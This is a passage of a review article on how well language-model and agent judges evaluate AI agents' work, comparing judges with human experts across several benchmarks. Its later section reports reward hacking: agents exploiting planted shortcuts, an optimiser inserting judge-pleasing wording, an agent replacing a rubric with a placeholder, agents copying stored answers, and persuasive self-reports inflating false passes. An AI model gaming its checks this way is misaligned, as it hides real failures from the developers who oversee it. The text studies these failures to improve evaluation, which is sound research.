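Zhuge and colleagues also compared each judge's overall pass rate with that of the consensus, but a judge can match that rate while disagreeing on many individual requirements. When given trajectories, the language-model judge disagreed with the experts on 107 of OpenHands's requirements. It still passed 43.2% of all the requirements, against the experts' 42.9%, because it wrongly passed about as many as it wrongly failed.

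The agent judge had the opposite problem with GPT-Pilot. Without trajectories, it passed 53.0% of the requirements, while the experts passed 44.8%. With dependencies, the experts scored GPT-Pilot and OpenHands almost equally, at 29.0% and 28.7%, but the agent judge gave them 39.9% and 26.5%. Its scores made GPT-Pilot look clearly better, even though it agreed with the experts on 84% and 90% of the individual verdicts. With trajectories, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The judge may have been too lenient because GPT-Pilot often pointed its programs at dummy data, as cn9o noticed, and a judge that only reads the files could mistake such a program for a working one.

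### Cost and time

The experts spent 86.5 hours in all, which would cost $1,297.50 at the researchers' assumed rate of $15 an hour. The agent judge took just under two hours and cost $30.58, about 2.3% of the experts' time and 2.4% of their cost. The language-model judge finished in 11 minutes but cost nearly as much as the agent judge, $29.63, because it could not select what to read.

The real saving could be larger, because $15 an hour is very little for an AI expert's time. But the human total covers three separate markings and a long debate, while the agent judge performed about as well as one person. One person's marking took about 19 hours on average, or $290 at the same wage, and the agent judge costs roughly a tenth of that. None of these figures includes the cost of designing the judge or collecting the trajectories.

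### What agreement with a consensus proves

Some of the experts' disagreements came from mistakes. A person who overlooks an error message near the end of a long log will change their verdict when a colleague points it out. Debate is good at correcting such mistakes, so the resulting consensus should be closer to the truth than any one person's first verdict.

Other disagreements arose because the experts read the requirements differently. After the first round, the three experts wrote down the rules they had been following. If a requirement failed only because of an earlier failure, 38bb marked it as though a minimal version of the earlier step existed. cn9o went by the exact wording and distrusted results without clear source code behind them. Suppose an agent on the speech task leaves a sensible chart in the right folder but no code that could have drawn it. By their written rules, 231a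 and 38bb would probably pass requirement 5 and cn9o would probably fail it, even if none of them had overlooked anything. In such a case the experts settle on a convention through debate, and a judge that follows another reasonable convention loses a point.

The agent judge's own disagreements with the experts include both factual mistakes and differences in how to read a requirement. Zhuge and colleagues analysed 36 of them, 18 of which concerned datasets or data processing. One was a factual mistake. By their account, OpenHands had made up a substitute for a well-known collection of news articles. The judge checked the file's location and contents and took it for the real thing, while the experts spotted the substitution. (Their table of examples lists the two verdicts the other way round.) In another case, the requirement said that settings such as the learning rate "are tuned" in a certain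 file. The judge found that the program set them and passed the work, but the experts took "tuned" to mean that the program should adjust them as it ran. The experts' reading is defensible, but so is the judge's, because many programmers would say they had tuned a setting after trying a few values by hand.

The study does not report how many of the experts' changed verdicts were corrections of fact and how many were agreements about wording. This matters for the claim that the agent judge does better than an average person. If cn9o mostly missed things, the judge was more accurate than cn9o, but if cn9o mostly applied a stricter rule, the judge just happened to share the majority's rule. The experts could have recorded whether each change came from seeing new evidence or accepting a new interpretation.

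The three original experts had also helped create the judge, so their consensus was worth checking with outsiders. For the 2025 version, Zhuge and colleagues paid ten graduate students in AI-related fields, none connected with the project, to mark seven pieces of OpenHands's work. The students' majority vote matched the consensus on 40 of the 42 requirements, compared with 39 for the experts' own majority vote. This is good evidence that the consensus was not peculiar to the experts, at least for OpenHands. The check didn't cover GPT-Pilot, on which both cn9o and the agent judge had differed most from the consensus.

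Even with a sound consensus, the experiment could not show that a judge was better than the group, because a judge's score went down whenever it was right about a requirement and the experts were wrong. The experts and the agent judge may also have missed the same faults. The agent judge ran no code, and neither did 231a or cn9o. Only 38bb's rules called for code that executes. Most of them could therefore have missed a fault that appears only when the program runs, though 38bb had the chance to raise it in the debate.

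The tasks also favoured an automatic judge. The researchers deliberately made the requirements explicit, binary and easy to check, and put anything subjective or vague among the preferences, which the agreement figures leave out. Every task was in AI development, where projects tend to follow a standard order from data to results. The programs were at most a few hundred lines long. In a large codebase the judge could not read everything relevant, and Zhuge and colleagues expect that the discarded search module would matter more there. They also expect the design to transfer to other fields without much difficulty, but did not test this. Shi and colleagues have since found that an agent judge did better than language-model judges in three domains, including web search and graphical interfaces.

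The coding agents were weak by present standards. Many of their failures were crude, such as missing files or dummy data, and a judge that opens the right file can easily catch a missing result. Stronger agents probably leave fewer crude failures and more that look like success, and 90% agreement on work from 2024 is weak evidence of how well a judge would detect those. Whether a judge should replace people depends not only on agreement but also on how much harm its mistakes would do.

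## How accurate judges of agents are, and which way they err

DevAI tested judges on one kind of work by three weak agents. Researchers have since built larger test sets from web searches, databases, office documents, phone apps and long computer sessions. These sets also show whether judges err by accepting work that failed (a false pass) or rejecting work that succeeded (a false fail). If a judge wrongly passes a refund task, the customer may never get the money, whereas a false fail makes a good agent look worse than it is.

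### What tools add

AJ-Bench, the test set by Shi and colleagues, contains 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, data systems and office software. A judge with tools can browse the web, read the files, query the database or look at the finished document. Shi and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on the same cases with and without tools. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over three runs. The "pass everything" column, derived from the published error rates, shows the score of a judge that accepts every case without reading it.

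| | Trajectories | Pass everything (derived) | GPT-5 mini: without → with tools | DeepSeek V3.2: without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 64 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 80 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 62 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 64 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Presentations | 42 | 67 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
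| Text documents | 24 | 67 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 67 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Average of the seven | | 67 | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Tools improved every score for DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini. With tools, DeepSeek outscored Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools at 75.1, but GPT-5 mini did not. Shi and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Pro with tools. They tested four other models on three of the seven task types, and tools raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

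Without tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek both had lower F1 scores than a judge that passes everything. But F1 ignores correct rejections. Balanced accuracy counts them, and a judge that passes everything scores 50% on it. Based on the published error rates, GPT-5 mini's balanced accuracy was about 61% without tools and 73% with them, and DeepSeek's was about 65% and 75%. Tools therefore helped both judges, but they still made many mistakes.

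With tools, GPT-5 mini gained an average of 24 points on office software and only 5 on the other tasks, while DeepSeek gained 14 and 12. Tools probably helped more on office software because those trajectories consist largely of clicks and keystrokes, and a click at certain coordinates gives a judge little information about how the slide now looks. A command that writes a file, by contrast, often contains the text it writes. On presentations, seeing the finished slides mainly helped GPT-5 mini recognise good work. It wrongly failed two thirds of the successful runs without tools but 29% with them, while its false passes hardly changed.

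The office results come from only 104 trajectories but make up three sevenths of the overall average. For DeepSeek on text documents, the 95% interval runs from 45 to 95 without tools and from 64 to 93 with them. Even these wide intervals reflect only the variation between three runs on the same cases, not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

DeepSeek, like GPT-5 mini, did not reliably benefit from more reasoning. With tools, it scored 77.3 without explicit reasoning and 77.1 with it. In most of its errors, it called suitable tools but then misread the result, or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. On databases, reasoning raised the share of errors that came from skipping a necessary check from 6% to 27%. In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found the duplicates and considered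 both readings of the instruction, but it excused the mistake because it decided that the agent's reading was defensible.

People supplied or checked most of the reference labels, but the labels for the 27 broad-search trajectories came from a majority vote of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. If those models share a mistake, a judge that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. These 27 trajectories count for a seventh of the overall average.

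### Why tools matter less for pairs of answers

The comparison in the survey by You and colleagues looks less favourable to agent judges. It covers three sets of paired answers, two of them described above, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. In the third, RM-Bench, the worse answer contains a subtle error and the style varies.

| Percentage correct | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
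|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, an agent judge that runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Four other agent judges | 52.0–87.6 | 50.2–66.9 | 44.8–51.9 |
| Three reasoning models without tools | 80.1–86.0 | 70.4–73.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

TIR-Judge was clearly ahead only on RM-Bench, and the other agent judges mostly did worse than the models without tools. But the survey compares systems with different underlying models and different training, whereas Shi and colleagues gave tools to the same model and measured the change. TIR-Judge led the best of the three reasoning models by 12 points on the coding part of RM-Bench and by 11 on ordinary chat. There is much less code to run in ordinary chat, so TIR-Judge's training probably explains part of its lead.

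The tasks differ too. A judge comparing two answers usually needs only knowledge and care to decide between them, whereas in AJ-Bench the decisive fact is often in a file or on a web page. Shi and colleagues also left out search tasks with short, easily verified answers because they considered them poor tests of an agent judge. That choice probably favoured judges with tools. Both results fit the view that tools help a judge when they give it access to evidence it lacks.

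### Hard cases without a reference answer

In many settings a judge can't look anything up. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model judges on plans for 3,808 office workflows. An agent received a request and a list of 8 to 19 tools, and had to write out the tool calls, usually about three, that would fulfil the request. A program compared the plan with a reference answer and scored the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request they covered. Each judge scored the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1.

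The main result is an "alignment" percentage. If the program gives a score $p$ and the judge gives $\ell$, then

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - |p - \ell|$$

averaged over the four scores and all the plans. Alignment fell as the researchers made the requests vaguer. On the hardest version, without the reference answer, Verma and colleagues report that all six judges ended up between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. They interpret this as a ceiling set mainly by the difficulty of the task.

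The individual results actually run from 69% to 85%, depending mostly on which agent wrote the plans. The formula suggests why. A judge that always gives full marks has $\ell = 1$, so its alignment is simply the agent's own average score. Such a judge would have done nearly as well as the real ones:

| Agent whose plans the judges marked (hard requests, no reference) | Average of six judges | Always full marks (derived) |
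|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 70.6% | 65.5% |

The judges' instructions made full marks the default. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents and by at most 1 point for the others. The wording therefore explains only part of the problem. For the most successful agent, the judges' scores were hardly more informative than assuming the work was correct.

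A reference answer did not help every judge. Averaged over all difficulty levels, it lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the order of the reference too closely and marked down other orders that would have worked.

### Phone tasks, and what errors do to rankings

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, built MobileJudgeBench from 931 recorded runs of four agents using 59 phone apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs and judged 53% of them successful. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

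The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, none of which could operate the phone. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge used the simplest method, which showed the model the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 small screenshots. None of the other five methods was significantly more accurate than the simplest one with any model. With GPT-5 mini, two of them used more than five times as much text and image data. A good record of a phone session seems to contain most of what a judge needs, which may be why simple judges did so much better here than on AJ-Bench.

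The researchers tested how judges' errors affect rankings by treating each agent on each of six benchmarks as a separate entry. They ranked the 24 entries by success rate, once with the human labels and once with each judge's verdicts. The most accurate judge's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human one, where 1 means the same order. The lowest correlation was 0.69, and judges' errors moved entries by up to 13 places.

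The judge with that worst correlation was right 79% of the time, and four less accurate judges ranked the entries better. Its precision was 91%, but it marked a third of the successful runs as failures. Across all 30 judges, precision did not correlate with ranking quality, while F1 had a correlation of 0.90. A judge can achieve high precision by failing every doubtful run, but this lowers some agents' scores more than others', because some agents produce many more doubtful runs.

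The ranking test was also fairly easy. Some of the differences among the 24 entries come from easier tasks rather than better agents. Ranking several closely matched agents on the same tasks would be harder, because much smaller errors could change the order.

### Judging every step

A single verdict on a long run doesn't show where the agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For every step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Language-model judges were then asked to do the same from the whole trajectory, including hundreds of screenshots.

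The best judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The human figures come from a second person who independently labelled the same steps.

| Average F1 over both possible answers | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

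The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal but much worse at recognising an impossible one. The completion score is slightly inflated because the researchers counted only steps where the judge had answered the earlier questions correctly. Still, over whole trajectories, the judge correctly determined whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the second person. The judge cost about 80 cents per task, while each annotator needed 5 to 20 hours.

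Judging whether a task is feasible is difficult because a menu option that seems to be missing may be in a submenu. The judge can see that the agent hasn't found the option, but must decide whether anyone could. People considered 15.3% of cases infeasible. GPT-5.6 Sol considered 9.7% infeasible without reasoning, and more reasoning lowered that to 5.1% at the highest setting.

### When the checking program is wrong

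As in the two airline tests, a program that checks outcomes can reject valid work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such programs with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories from web tasks and found that the programs tended to under-report the agents' success.

AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks that Wang, Gu and colleagues used, comes with its own checking programs. People agreed with 98.6% of the programs' passes, but the programs rejected about 13% of the runs that people considered successful. The simple judge with GPT-5 mini rejected 6% of those runs, but only 87% of its passes were correct. A team that wants to avoid false passes would prefer the programs, while one that wants to credit unusual solutions might prefer the judge.

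AgentJudgeBench's scoring program has a similar weakness. A person who reviewed 480 of its scores agreed with 92.7% of them, but with only 82.5% of those for tool arguments. In most of the disagreements over tool arguments, the agent had included an extra detail that the tool allowed but the reference answer lacked. In such cases, a judge could be marked wrong for a correct judgment, as in DevAI.

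### Leniency and strictness

A judge is lenient if it tends to pass failed work. One likely cause is that judges see signs of success but nothing that points to a missing requirement. In one phone task, an agent had to find the nearest car park. It opened a car park's page, and the judges accepted this without checking whether another was closer. In another task, the right text was on the screen, but the agent had never saved the note.

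Judges still tend to pass failed work when they have tools. In AJ-Bench, DeepSeek with tools wrongly rejected only 9% of the successful file tasks and 6% of the successful database tasks, but it passed 49% of the failed file tasks and 57% of the failed database tasks. Tools sharply reduced how often it rejected successful file tasks, but hardly changed how often it passed failed work.

The direction of error depends on the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected the phone runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL 72B, 71 of 78 such errors were false passes. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of 48 were false fails. GPT-5 mini sometimes failed an agent for not doing something the task didn't require, such as sending a message when it only had to open a new chat. Changing a judge's model can therefore make a lenient evaluation strict, even if the instructions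 stay the same.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate work by its own model or a closely related one. The judge may favour a style it would have used itself, or may lack the same knowledge that the agent lacked. Comparing a judge's error rates across agents can't alone establish self-preference, because some agents' failures are harder for every judge to detect.

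On the phone tasks, GPT-5 mini passed 23.3% of its own failed runs and 8.7% of other agents' failed runs. This looks like strong self-preference. Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore checked whether judges built on the other four models had the same gap:

$$\text{excess leniency} = (f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{other}}) - (\bar{g}_{\text{own}} - \bar{g}_{\text{other}})$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the judge passes failed runs, and $\bar{g}$ is the average rate for the other four models on the same two groups of runs. The gap between the two groups is 14.6 points for GPT-5 mini and 12.5 for the other models, a difference of 2.1 points (95% interval −3.4 to 7.8). Most of GPT-5 mini's apparent favouritism arose because the other models also passed its failed runs more often. Qwen was 8.8 points harsher on its own family.

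With the simple judging method alone, GPT-5 mini did show an excess of 11 points. The evidence is weak because it comes from 56 failed runs and the interval starts at 0.8, but it concerns the method that was otherwise the most accurate for that model.

Verma and colleagues found no general self-preference in GPT-5.4 either. The only exception was the order of its own tool calls, which it overrated by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.01 for other agents' calls. This could reflect a preference for its own way of ordering the steps of a task, though the researchers did not test this in a controlled experiment.

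OSWorld-Pro offers a weaker check on whether judges favor themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and one of the agents, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues were reassured that its scores put it behind four Claude models. But a judge could add several points to its own score and still come fifth. Only comparing the judge's scores with human labels for each agent would rule that out.

### Order and length

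A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position, as Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench. The judges of phone, office and computer tasks described here avoid this problem because they mark one run at a time, but they can still give too much weight to one part of a run. In 12 of GPT-5 mini's 30 persistent false fails on phone tasks, the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier proof of success. For example, an agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, so the judges didn't see the folder in the last screenshot. Showing GPT-5 mini up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 90.8%.

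More material helps only if the judge can still read it. When Wang, Gu and colleagues kept the total number of pixels constant, GPT-5 mini was 90.8% accurate with 48 small screenshots and 86.7% accurate with 192 smaller ones.

Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. When they judge an agent's run, length may mislead them in the other direction. In office tasks, successful runs are usually shorter because a failing agent often keeps trying, so a judge could score well by treating a long run as a bad sign. Shi and colleagues therefore included long successes and short failures. This makes their test fairer, but the test doesn't measure how much judges would otherwise rely on length.

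### Trust in the agent's own account

A trajectory usually contains the agent's explanation of what it is doing, and a judge may accept that explanation in place of evidence. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of error that judges make on web tasks: believing the agent's mistaken reasoning, overlooking a conflict between the agent's description and the page, missing a detail of the instruction, and misunderstanding the purpose of an action.

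Removing the agent's explanation doesn't clearly make judges more accurate. On phone tasks with only three screenshots, including it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and made no difference to Qwen's. A judge can learn from the explanation what happened between screenshots. But these results are averages over ordinary agents, most of which presumably weren't trying to mislead anyone, so they are weak evidence about how much harm a persuasive false explanation could do.

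In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, the judge receives the task, the agent's output, one criterion and a log of what the agent changed, but not the trajectory. The log is better evidence than the agent's own account, although the output may still contain false claims. As a final check, the researchers had the judge grade a reference answer for every task, and it made no mistakes, but a judge that passed everything would have done just as well.

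### Errors that judges share

On the hard requests in AgentJudgeBench, combining all six judges gave an alignment of 79.5%, slightly below the best single judge. A vote would correct many mistakes if the judges made them independently, but Verma and colleagues conclude that the judges tend to fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

The results on the phone tasks support the same conclusion. Of the 931 runs, GPT-5 mini got 48 wrong under nearly every method, and Qwen did so for 78. The two sets shared 22 runs, whereas about four would overlap by chance if the errors were unrelated. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that some of these runs may be ambiguous. When GPT-5 mini judged runs with all six methods and a run was accepted if at least three passed it, the F1 was 91.6, the same as for the simple method alone.

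A judge can also miss the same error as the agent. In one AJ-Bench task, an agent had to repair a program that recognises objects in three-dimensional scans. One layer of the network was wrongly set to expect 256 inputs instead of 512, but the agent missed this and changed something else. The judge opened the right file but mostly traced the consequences of the agent's change and never checked the faulty layer. It had access to all the evidence but lacked the same knowledge as the agent, so another tool or a second judge with the same gap would not have helped.

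## What happens when agents are optimised against a judge

In the tests described so far, judges marked agents' finished work. Developers also use a judge's verdicts to improve agents. They may run an agent many times and keep an attempt that passes, rewrite its instructions until more attempts pass, or train the underlying model on the verdicts. These methods all favour whatever passes, including bad work that the judge overrates. Researchers call it gaming, or reward hacking, when a score rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure, even if nobody intended it.

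### Choosing from many attempts

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good attempts and 10% of the bad ones. The judge then passes 90 good attempts and 90 bad ones, so half of the attempts it passes are bad. Yet its agreement rate is 90%, about the same as the agent judge's on DevAI. If half the attempts had been good, only 10% of those passed would have been bad at the same error rates.

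More attempts help only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes $N$ attempts at a task and submits one of those that passed, chosen at random. If a share $p$ of attempts are good, and the judge passes a share $\tau$ of good attempts and $f$ of bad ones, the chance of submitting a good attempt is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

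Here $s$ is the chance that an attempt passes, and $a/s$ is the judge's precision. In the example, $a = 0.09$ and $s = 0.18$:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is good | Chance of submitting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

With 50 attempts, the agent almost always produces a good one, but the system still submits a bad one half the time.

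*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested selection on 512 school maths questions with 32 answers each. A perfect checker picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions. Reversing 10% of its verdicts, which gives the same error rates as in the example, cut this to 53.1%. Reversing 30% cut it to 28.7%, not far above the 21% from choosing at random. If every question had been equally hard, the formula would predict about 71% with 10% reversed. The measured figure was probably lower because some questions were much harder than others, and when nearly all the answers to a question are wrong, most of the answers the checker passes are wrong too.

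*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when human experts re-marked maths answers that an automatic checker had passed. The experts rejected 28% of these answers on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The stricter of two model judges found about half as many errors as the experts did.

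*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. The highest-scoring of many attempts tends to be high on all three, so its score is usually higher than its true quality.

### When the attempts change

Choosing among attempts leaves the attempts themselves unchanged. Training an agent or rewriting its instructions changes what it produces, so a judge's error rates on the old work may not apply to the new. In the example, suppose the agent gets no better at its task but its bad attempts become more convincing:

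| Bad attempts that pass | Measured pass rate | Real success rate | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 10% | 75% |
| 60% | 63% | 10% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A developer who sees only the second column would think the agent had become five times as good.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports this effect in a small model, Qwen3 4B. The model answered school maths questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted (the pass rate) had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the pass rate was not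 inflated.

Zhou had restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left room for a large gap between the pass rate and the real success rate. The gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, because the pass rate can exceed the success rate only when wrong answers pass. When the model could reason freely and got 84% right, the gap after training was only 9 points. Gaming also doesn't always occur. With a Gemma model as both agent and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five training runs.

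### Self-improving agents in commercial use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of letting language models rewrite the instructions of working agents. Most of the agents reviewed contracts or checked clauses against company policy. One model diagnosed an agent's failures, a second (the optimiser) proposed a change to its instructions, and a third graded the proposal. Ordinary programs also checked each proposal and could reject it regardless of the grade. A coordinating agent then applied the change, reran the tests and undid the change if the pass rate fell.

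In the policy checks, a language-model judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The optimiser added stock wording that the judge favoured, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems. The size of the increase is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, and none of Wahi's test suites has a number of cases that could give both percentages.

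Wahi also tuned a judge of code quality, which scored code directories from 1 to 5. Its scores matched the human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but matched the labels on the full set of 54 only 51.9% of the time. Tuning to the peculiarities of a small subset probably explains much of the drop, though with only 15 cases, chance could explain some of it. The labels also differ, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest.

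Four rounds of rewriting this judge's rubric brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which meant agreement on five more directories.

The program checks intervened 13 times in about fifty rounds of changes. Six interventions undid changes that the grading model had approved but that had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three blocked instructions that told an agent to read files or run commands. Two enforced a limit on added examples, but the optimiser's instructions had allowed more examples than the program did, so exceeding the limit wasn't an attempt at gaming.

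An impossible test case also exposed agents that had copied stored answers. The case mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Runs with access to the stored answers passed it and scored 100% on the suite, while the same agent scored 68.1% without that access. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases.

The remaining intervention may not have succeeded. The optimiser had replaced the code judge's rubric with a placeholder, so the scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and gave every directory a default score of 3. This happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the broken version beat the original. According to the log, an automatic check caught this, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit did.

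None of the logged interventions matches the stock wording that raised the pass rate to 80.0%. The rule for undoing changes could not have caught this wording, because the rule applies only when the pass rate falls. Testing on held-out cases would also have missed it if the same judge had marked them.

### Human votes and checking programs

Human judges can be gamed in the same way. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise preferences. In 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens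 rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one.

Developers can also benefit from luck if they test several versions and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of their own model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

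LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, but a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from the noise. LMArena argues more convincingly that the effect is small. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive.

Deliberate manipulation could do more damage. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using 100,000 recorded votes covering 55 models. Single strategies raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining strategies raised a model by as many as 45. On the live site, manipulators would have to get past bot detection and voting limits.

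Checking programs are not inherently safer than AI judges. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. They then repaired four benchmarks until fewer than 10% of the tasks remained exploitable.

That audit deliberately looked for weaknesses, but agents also exploit them without being told to. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Two model judges, which could see the hidden results, classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Instructing agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted, the rate is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, but the hidden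 data did show that some gains in the public score were not real.

Developers can often fix a faulty program once someone finds the fault, but it is harder to remove a judge's preference for lively or confident answers, whether the judge is a person or a model.

### What the defences leave open

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written account of its work can increase false passes by up to 90%. Warning judges not to trust the account reduced the effect but did not remove it, and judges that were harder to mislead often failed more good work. A better defence is for the judge to gather evidence from the environment, for instance by opening the list of train bookings to check a booking. But the judge may still misread what it finds, as DeepSeek often did in AJ-Bench, and an agent with enough access could alter the evidence.

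Where there is no environment to inspect, the judge can sometimes solve the problem itself. In Zhou's maths test, Qwen3 4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer. When it had to write down its own answer before using the agent's, it accepted only 1.2%. This method requires a judge that can do the task and an answer that it can match exactly. On programming problems, the same rule made a smaller judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

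Developers can also keep a second judge out of the optimisation and compare its scores with those of the first. If the second judge's scores fall while the first judge's rise, that is a sign of gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias could not cause this pattern, because it would shift the second judge's scores by a constant amount. If both sets of scores rise, the agent may have improved, or it may be fooling both judges. When Zhou trained a model against three judges from different families at once, the share of wrong answers accepted by a held-out judge rose from 56% to 85%, with no change in true accuracy.

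Having people review a fresh sample of the work the judge passed avoids relying on another model. The sample should come from work the agent produced after the optimisation, since older work can't reveal new ways of passing. Even a small sample can expose severe gaming. If half of all passes are bad, a random sample of 50 will usually give an estimate between about 36% and 64%. But if only one pass in a hundred is a serious failure, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing every case.

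If a developer tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until it has received 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes correct for a score that was high by chance, but not for a style that voters overrate.

Program checks work best when the agent can't reach them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, runs its checker offline, in a separate environment with hidden inputs. After reviewing all 2,912 leaderboard runs, the researchers set eight scores to zero, which changed no model's rank. They caution that finding no cheating in a run doesn't prove there was none. Even a well-protected program can't check whether an agent's explanation of a contract problem makes sense, so Wahi still relies on a language-model judge for that.

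## Can agents replace human judges? The argument, premise by premise

Human judges are slow and expensive. As You and colleagues point out, this hurts most when evaluation has to run continuously, for example while developers train a model or keep a large leaderboard up to date. Developers therefore have a good reason to want a replacement, but the case for using an agent judge rests on four premises:

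1. An agent judge agrees with people as well as another person does.
2. This agreement carries over to new tasks and stronger agents.
3. The judge's errors fall evenly on the agents it compares.
4. A human judge contributes only the verdict.

Not every use of a judge needs all four. A developer who follows one agent's pass rate from week to week doesn't need the judge to treat rival agents evenly, but someone who publishes a ranking does.

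### Agreement with people

On the DevAI programming tasks, an agent judge matched the experts' consensus about as often as the average expert did. This supports the first premise. However, each expert helped form that consensus, and the experiment had no rule for how close is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides such a rule.

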